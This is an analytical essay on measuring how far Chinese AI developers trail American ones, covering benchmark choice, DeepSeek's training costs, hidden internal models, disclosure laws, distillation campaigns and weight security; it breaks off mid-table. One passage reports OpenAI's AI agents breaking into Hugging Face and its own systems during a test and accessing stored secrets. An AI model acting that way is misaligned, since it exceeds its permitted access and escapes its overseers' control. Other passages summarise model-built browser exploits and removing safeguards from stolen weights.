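Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. It also compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones, and found an average lag of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months, so even one organization's two measures of the same gap can imply different lags.

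It is hard to convert a gap in scores into months, partly because the leaders advance in jumps. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. A 17-point gain takes 14 months at the average pace, but an American model had first passed K3's score in March, only eight months before the November record.

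CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 Pro is an estimate of general ability. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but was still behind the leading American models.

In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the newer estimate came from 70 tests of narrow skills, and that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

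Experts' overall judgments of the US lead vary about as much. CNAS puts it at 3 to 12 months, according to 虎嗅网's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts it at two to three months, about one generation of models. After K3 came out, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks, and quoted the Washington analyst Ryan Fedasiuk: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

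### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber or biological skills. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but only models eight months old on the list CAISI committed to before seeing the results.

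A rival's position on independent indexes also depends on which tests the index makers choose. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. That seems fair, though a government worried about automated research might reasonably care a lot about coding.

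Developers can also tune their models to public tests. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, but by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. This difference is weaker evidence of tuning than it seems, because OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41% on the same two tests, close to V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. Unless OpenAI tuned its model too, PortBench is probably harder, and so better at separating strong models from middling ones.

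An agent's score also depends on the evaluator's setup, which includes the agent's instructions, the software that lets it run commands and the number of tokens it may use. CAISI gives every model the same software and token limits, and acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Equal conditions make the comparison fair, but they may not show what a model can do with the best setup, which its owner would use. To rule out mistakes in its own setup, CAISI checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA result.

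Sometimes an evaluator can't run all the tests it wants. When CAISI and its British counterpart examined K3's cyber abilities in July, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. K3's overall cyber score is therefore based on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) nevertheless illustrate how the gap depends on what counts as success. On that benchmark, which gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack on the software inside the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%. But it never reached the final stage, running its own code on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated corporate network, K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three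 months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The most capable models complete it six or seven times in ten. So K3 was about three months behind in completing the attack at all, and further behind in completing it reliably.

Cost can change the comparison again, because a cheaper model can make more attempts on the same budget. Suppose a leader's model solves a problem 30% of the time at $10 a try, and a follower's solves it 10% of the time at $2 a try. For $10, the follower's model can make five independent tries, which gives it about a 41% chance of solving the problem. The weaker model is then better value, as long as someone can tell which try worked.

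Prices per token are a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. V4 Pro costs 23% less than GPT-5.4 mini for each token it writes, but more than twice as much for each new token it reads. When CAISI compared the full cost of tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, and it was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings in September 2025, so DeepSeek had improved considerably on cost. However, these comparisons use the prices developers charge, which can be lower than what it costs them to run the models.

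### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek is also the best-known case of outsiders trying to judge a rival from what it said it had spent. In December 2024 the company published a technical report on its V3 model with this calculation:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
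| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This much work would take about 57 days on the 2,048 Nvidia H800s that DeepSeek used. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted to meet American export rules. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which alarmed investors. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

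DeepSeek calculated its published total using an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Buying 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost $61 million, eleven times that total. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries and every other chip the company had. DeepSeek didn't hide any of this, but people repeated the figure without the explanation.

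DeepSeek published R1's own cost in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. It had used about 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, which comes to $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1 was built on V3, so this figure has to be added to V3's $5.6 million. It also excludes most of the research that led to R1.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. The server figure is nearly 300 times the cost of V3's training run, but the two are consistent because the first covers the company's equipment and the second covers using part of it for two months. An analyst needs the larger figure to judge whether a rival can afford to compete, while the training cost is better for judging how efficient the rival's methods are, provided there is a comparable figure to set it against.

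A fair comparison favors DeepSeek, but not by a miraculous margin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is several times V3's figure. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Sonnet, a figure it labels speculative, and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3, about an eighth as much. V3 came out six months after Sonnet's first version and scored about 3 points higher on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's methods were clearly very efficient, even if some of the gain came from training on stronger models' outputs.

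R1 also showed that DeepSeek was close behind. It scored 139.7 on the index, 3 points below OpenAI's o1, which was a month old, although OpenAI had already announced the stronger o3. But the episode was a poor guide to what would happen next. The gap between DeepSeek's newest model and the best American one on the day of its release was:

| DeepSeek model | Released | Points behind |
|---|---|---|
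| R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 12.5 |
| V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 7.3 |

Anyone who concluded in January 2025 that DeepSeek was about to overtake the American labs was wrong, since it still had not done so a year and a half later. Outsiders could not have predicted the outcome from V3's training cost, because it didn't show how much compute DeepSeek had for its next models or how quickly its competitors would improve.

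### What open weights let outsiders check

DeepSeek published V3's weights, so outsiders could test part of its cost claim for themselves. Anyone with the files can count the weights (671 billion in V3) and see from the design that the model uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

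DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or 17% of an H800's top speed with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek mostly used. That percentage is ordinary for a large training run.

The check would have caught some false claims. If DeepSeek had really used three times as much text in the same number of chip-hours, its chips would have had to run at about half their top speed, which is hard to believe. But the check would not catch a company that understated the text and the chip-hours by the same factor, because the weights don't record how much text the model was trained on. Still, Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for several DeepSeek models "confident" and its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative",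 and it lists the compute for most other recent closed American models as unknown.

Released weights also make test results easier to trust. CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented, so it controlled the settings, and DeepSeek could not swap in a different model or block a test. With the weights, outsiders can run tests that go well beyond benchmarks. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

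An evaluator who has the weights can also train the model further. Ordinary tests can understate what a model's owner could do with it, because the released version may refuse dangerous requests or lack practice at a particular skill. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous it could become. A foreign government with enough chips could do the same with any published Chinese model and learn much more about its limits than it would from a fixed set of questions.

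An evaluator who fails to bring out an ability through further training can't be sure that a better-funded team would fail too. Nor can anyone work out how a model will behave just by inspecting its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

A released model's files leave out much of what an analyst most wants to know. They don't include the training data, which may be the main reason one developer gets more from its chips than another. They also don't show how many training runs failed before one worked, so a rival that succeeded on its tenth try looks the same as one that succeeded on its first. Knowing the number of failures would help an analyst predict how soon the rival could succeed again.

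An analyst also has to know which companies' weights to examine. Gul writes that dozens of Chinese companies are producing competitive models and that their releases tend to come unexpectedly. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. The food delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 that was among the three most used on the marketplace OpenRouter by the end of that month.

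Even a perfect evaluation would go out of date quickly. V4 Pro gained 6 points on Epoch AI's index in less than four months between April and August 2026. At the frontier's average pace, that gain would take about five months. Nothing in the April weights indicated how good the update would be.

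## Allowing for models a rival has not released

By the time outsiders can test a rival's new model, the rival has often finished a better one. In July 2026 Anthropic trained a model, known publicly only as Model 2, that it planned to use internally and never sell. An analyst who has scored a rival's best public model therefore has to raise that score to account for unreleased models. The size of the increase depends on how long the rival keeps its models to itself and how quickly they are improving.

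### Why developers hold models back

Developers spend part of the delay testing a new model for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse and preparing to serve it to many customers. They may also give outside testers access, though Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports complaints about short testing windows and limited access. Companies give this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

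A model can also be too expensive to offer to the public and still be worth running for a few hundred researchers. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that a researcher at the company's 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth of tokens a day in mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Few customers would pay that much. Serving customers also ties up chips that the company's own researchers could use.

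Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking skills, but developers also hold back less worrying models. In 2025 an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. After GPT-5 came out that August, Acharya and Delaney wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI would not release the mathematics model for months.

Releasing a model shows competitors what is possible and lets them train on its outputs. A developer loses most by releasing a model that is good at AI research. In a version of their article for AI Frontiers, Acharya and Delaney argue that a company with such a model "has every reason to guard that advantage jealously", and that developers may never release some important systems.

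Competition also pushes developers to release models sooner, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing them, so their staff don't learn about new abilities much earlier than everyone else. That may be true of most models a company intends to sell, but Model 2 was not one of them.

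### From training to release

The end of training is hard to pin down because one pretraining run can lead to several models. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) infers from Anthropic's loss figures that Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5 came from the same run. If so, Anthropic had done the most expensive part of the work for Mythos 5 before outsiders saw Mythos Preview.

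Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, and it can begin before training is complete. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks the start of internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. For a rival worried about automated AI research, the first date matters more, because from then on the model could help build its successors. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly argues that safety testing just before release does not catch harm the model causes earlier inside the company.

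In a limited preview, the developer gives the model to chosen customers or partners. Outsiders know that the model exists, but most can't test it. General release comes last, and it doesn't always reach every country at once. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and notes that companies have sometimes released models late in Europe or not at all.

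The dates that outsiders have for these stages are patchy:

| Model | Inside the company | First outside access | Lag | How firm the dates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | 7 months | Both known |
| o1 | Existed by about November 2023 | Public preview, September 2024 | 10 months | First date inferred |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff had an early version on February 24, 2026 | Limited preview, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks | Both known |
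| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undated | Probably June 26, 2026 | Unknown | Release date inferred |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Undated | Selected users, by October 28, 2026 | Unknown | Latest possible date |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | Existed by November 22, 2026 | None by then | Unknown | Latest possible date |

The first date for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is ten months before its release, because Redwood Research says OpenAI kept it secret for that long. The date for GPT-5.6 Sol is the one on METR's evaluation, as listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is probably also the release date, because METR's reports on o1-preview and GPT-5 are dated the day those models were released. The date for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, October 28, is the day the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index, when only selected users had access to the model.

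GPT-4's seven-month lag in the table starts at the end of pretraining, while Mythos Preview's six-week lag starts when staff got access to an early version, by which time Anthropic had already done much of the training. The table therefore doesn't show that lags have fallen from seven months to six weeks. Counted from the end of pretraining, Mythos Preview's lag would be longer, and most outsiders still couldn't use the model when the six weeks were over.

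The last model in the table is the unreleased one on OpenAI's loss chart. At the 2026 pace, its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra equals a little over two months of pretraining progress, although the chart doesn't show how much of the model's later training OpenAI had completed.

Sometimes an unreleased model becomes known by accident. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, information about Mythos Preview became public before Anthropic intended because someone had misconfigured the company's content management system. A rival could have learned from the leak that a strong model was coming, but would still have had to guess how strong it was.

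### METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside group, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic also placed unreleased models on the same graph as public ones, a comparison that matters to rivals, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

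The most capable was Model 4, which Anthropic trained in September and October. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, gives its score as 178.6. The public models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had 174.5 and 172.5, so Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of the better one. Anthropic's scores had been rising by 15 points a year until October 2025, and METR estimated that they had risen by 29 points a year since then. To convert the gap into time, divide it by the pace:

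4.1 / 29 = 0.14 years, or about 7 weeks

At the old pace, the same gap would equal about 14 weeks of progress. Under METR's alternative analyses of the scores, the new pace is 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, so the gap would equal 5 to 13 weeks. Even with an exact score for a rival's hidden model, an analyst who is unsure how fast the rival is improving is therefore unsure how many months ahead that model is.

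Model 4's score was also inexact. The model got more than half the answers right on all 15 benchmarks it took, so the tests were becoming too easy to measure it well. Three of the benchmarks also seemed to contain faulty or extremely hard questions. Without those three, Model 4's score rises by 1.1 points, or about two weeks of progress at the new pace.

Two other comparisons of Anthropic's models give different gaps:

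| Unreleased model | Points ahead of | Gap at 29 points a year | Gap at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2, trained in July | Mythos 5, by 1.5 | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Model 4, trained in September and October | Opus 5.5, by 4.1 | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Model disclosed on December 4 | Fable 5.2, by 6.9 | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |

Lifland took the December figures, 186.3 and 179.4, from Anthropic's post about its pretraining loss. The gap grew each time, but three measurements don't establish a trend, because the size of the gap depends on when it is measured. It is largest just before a release and shrinks as soon as the new model comes out. For example, Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher than Model 4 and was public by late November, so outsiders had a model about as good as Model 4 within three months of Model 4's training, although Anthropic had a better one by then.

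A general index can also miss the ability that matters most. In its August risk report, Anthropic called Model 2 only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 did much better than Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills an internal model didn't need. If so, Model 2's overall score understates how useful it was for AI research.

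Access to the same model doesn't guarantee the same results, either. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. That figure is loose, but a government that has tested a rival's public model on a modest budget may still not know what the rival can do with it.

### The argument over the trend lines

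The hidden models also changed the estimate of Anthropic's pace. In August, Anthropic had suggested that its apparent acceleration might be a one-time jump. METR fitted two trends to the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models, one with a one-time jump and one with a lasting speed-up, then checked how well each predicted the scores of four later models. According to 新智元, the speed-up trend was off by 1.9 points and the jump trend by 3.9. The speed-up trend also did better in 81% of METR's resamples of the data.

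Three of those four later models were unreleased, so an outsider repeating the test with public information would have had only Opus 5.5 from that group. Mowshowitz says including the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times (the figure in an Anthropic system card) to about 1.9 times.

dprkay was less convinced after removing METR's trend lines from the graph and drawing several new ones. METR's test counts against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos Preview combined with a smaller speed-up, to 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the scores quite well. This objection seems fair to me, since METR compared two simple explanations and the truth could be a mixture. dprkay guesses that the pace has only recently doubled and was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. The change could also be partly noise, since there are so few models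 and the margins of error are so wide.

Public data may be enough to show a change of pace, since nostalgebraist sees one for Anthropic in the ordinary public index. The exact pace makes only a modest difference to estimates of Anthropic's hidden lead. At 1.5 times the old pace, Model 4's 4.1 points would correspond to about nine and a half weeks instead of seven.

### What a lag costs when progress speeds up

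Suppose outsiders always see a developer's models six months late. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the hidden models are ahead of the public ones by a factor of

2^(lag / doubling time)

With a six-month lag and a doubling time of 12 months, the factor is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4. If the doubling time falls to 3 months, the factor rises to 2^(6/3), or 4. Outsiders' information becomes much worse even though the developer is no more secretive. To keep the factor at 1.4, the lag would have to shrink from six months to six weeks.

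METR's time horizons show what this means in practice, since they doubled every seven months in early 2025 and every 3.6 months by late 2026:

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 months | 1.8 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 10.1 |

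The best public models can do tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. At the current pace, a developer's internal models could do tasks of up to about 35 hours at the same success rate if they were six weeks ahead, and up to about 86 hours if they were six months ahead.

The lag also reduces a rival's time to react by the same amount. If the threshold is a working month, public models would need about nine and a half months to reach it, while a developer with a six-month lead would need only about three and a half. Public models would still look far from the threshold when the developer's unreleased models crossed it.

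Delaying releases for safety therefore has a drawback. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between public and internal models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand and respond to it. The argument also applies to foreign governments, because withholding a dangerous model from criminals prevents analysts abroad from examining it, and they may then assume that the developer has something worse.

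### What developers must tell governments

In January 2026, METR published a guide to help company staff understand four sets of rules for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU Code of Practice and Illinois' SB 315. The first three partly cover models that a developer uses only internally.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must publish a separate report on each new frontier model, but only when it makes the model available to others, so a model like Model 2 would not require one.

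New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the European market. The report should cover how they have used the model themselves, including to develop other models. If a company delays its European release or never sells the model there, the report may come late or not at all.

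These rules would give officials limited information about a capability jump. A summary of risks need not include a model's benchmark scores or the date its training ended. A quarterly report can also be out of date when it arrives. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gain about 7 points in three months, slightly more than the gap between its best public and best internal models in December.

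Both state laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer with efficient enough methods could build a very capable model that falls outside the definition.

A home government can ask for more. California's law lets the state pass what it receives to federal officials, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. But so far the federal government has relied mostly on companies' goodwill. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have been the main source of information about the technology and its risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

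China has no right to any of these reports. SB 53 exempts developers' summaries from California's public records law, partly because the summaries could reveal trade secrets or threaten national security. The American government is also unlikely to learn about Chinese developers' internal models this way, because a Chinese developer that does no business in California has little reason to report them to a state office there.

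Independent assessments don't solve this, because companies can redact them. METR says some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged a risk of losing future access to companies if it criticized the redactions.

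## Allowing for stolen weights and distillation

A follower that steals the weights of an unreleased model has that model at once, whatever progress its own researchers have made. A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. In both cases the follower benefits from another company's chips and research, so its own chips are a poor guide to what its models can do.

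With stolen weights, a follower can run the model at full strength, train it further and remove its safeguards. The follower does not get the training data, the failed experiments or the people who learned from them, so it may be unable to build the next model. It also needs its own chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the planned size of GLM-5.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, as roughly 3 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model would fit on an ordinary three-terabyte hard drive, but each running copy would fill the memory of at least 38 H100s. A follower with 81,000 H100s, about the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, could therefore run at most about 2,100 copies. Each copy would be as capable as the leader's, but a leader with ten times the chips could get ten times as much work done.

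Distillation is slower. The follower learns only what the stronger model shows in its answers, and it has to keep going back for more.

### How much ability distillation passes on

In distillation, a developer trains its own "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to many questions. The technique is common and generally legal, and developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) says it appeals to a company short of chips because the company pays for a difficult answer once and can then use it in training repeatedly.

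A student model can learn much more from worked solutions than from final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, with 3 billion weights, on solutions from three commercial models. On grade-school math problems, the student got under 1% right before training, 3% after seeing only questions and answers, and 52% to 55% after seeing worked solutions. Worked solutions added at most 5 points on competition problems, where the student went from 1% to 11% with questions and answers alone and to between 12% and 16% with worked solutions.

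A student that small may not be able to follow harder reasoning. DeepSeek got better results with a larger student in its January 2025 paper on R1, where it trained a model with 32 billion weights on R1's solutions. The student solved 73% of the problems on a hard mathematics contest, against 80% for R1. When DeepSeek put the same base model through large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's solutions, the model solved 47%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works very well for smaller models, but that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

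Mathematics is a favorable case for distillation, because a developer can easily check which solutions to keep. A student model also learns mainly the skills its developer thought to ask about, so it may do well on tests of those skills and worse on others. This may be one reason DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked closer to the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar point in an April 2026 memo, which ASIS International summarizes as saying that distilled products can appear to match the originals on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

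The teacher can also grade the student's work. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a student that learns from grades could in principle go beyond imitation and overtake its teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks, and American officials say Claude Fable 5 was one of Kimi K3's teachers.

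Still, a developer that relies on distillation depends on someone else to keep advancing. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model, warned in 2024 that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Anthropic later reported an example of this dependence, saying that the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

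### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI complained about distillation in a letter to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic publicly alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the same committee in written testimony that Google and xAI have made similar accusations.

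In a June letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Reuters, which saw the letter, reports that Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day.

It is hard to estimate from such numbers how much ability a rival gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (a guess for illustration), the Alibaba campaign would have produced about 58 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would come to 0.002%. Both amounts are far too small to replace pretraining, but later training needs much less data, and the Shanghai team thought 5,000 answers were worth using.

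In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models. On Beijing's role, the agencies said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

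None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In the summer, China's Ministry of Commerce had responded to the accusations about Kimi K3 by flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington harmed Chinese interests, Calcalist reports. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

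Outsiders can't check the alleged numbers because only the American companies can see the traffic. Those companies also benefit from restrictions on their competitors. But the ministry's flat denial is hard to believe. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne's version of the story describes several in which Chinese researchers openly say they trained models on the outputs of American ones. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

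For an analyst, the more important dispute is about how much of China's progress came from copying. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What happened when the teachers resisted

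A crackdown on distillation is a rough test of these two views, because a developer that depends heavily on a teacher model should slow down when it loses access. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover large-scale distillation, so most of the early efforts to stop it came from the companies themselves.

Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says that DeepSeek's flagship has stalled too.

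This is only modest evidence of dependence. The claim about Z.AI's delay rests on one anonymous source, and new American limits on overseas chips are likely to cause further delay. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the company is making some progress independently. The crackdown also has not ended distillation. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese companies have turned to Google's latest models.

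The three agencies suggest that American companies secretly make subtle changes to the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that innocent customers could get worse answers too. Altering answers would also make forecasting harder for the copiers, because a developer that trained on them might misjudge its own next model. Anyone spying on that developer's internal forecasts would pick up the same mistake.

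### How well developers protect their weights

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The first level should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should stop most routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers, and the fifth should stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND thought reaching the fifth level would take years of further work and help from government security agencies.

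A state that believes its survival is at stake would presumably make the theft a top priority, so only the fifth level would be enough. Developers have aimed lower. When Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, it said the standard covered criminal groups and corporate spies, among others, but not sophisticated insiders or state programs aimed specifically at the company. Developers may have improved their security a good deal since then, but they have good reason not to publish the details, so outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached.

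Public incidents give some indication of the risk, though they mostly involve things other than weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and access keys. Such secrets are not weights, but the incident shows that a leading developer's internal defenses could fail against its own software. Anthropic's accidental leak about Mythos Preview in spring 2026 exposed information about the model, not the model itself.

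An older case involved methods. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A thief who had only a model's weights would lack this kind of knowledge.

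In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that any developer can make its weights completely safe from a determined state. People make mistakes, take bribes and give in to blackmail, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Extreme security could also put off talented researchers, and gathering the whole project in one guarded place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

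### From twelve months behind to zero

Suppose a follower is 12 months behind the leader on its own work, and the leader advances by one month's progress each month. The follower's position then depends on which shortcut it takes and on what it can do afterwards. All the rates here are invented:

| What the follower does | Months behind at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
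| Works alone, at the leader's pace | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Steals the leader's best model, then makes no progress | 0 | 6 | 12 |
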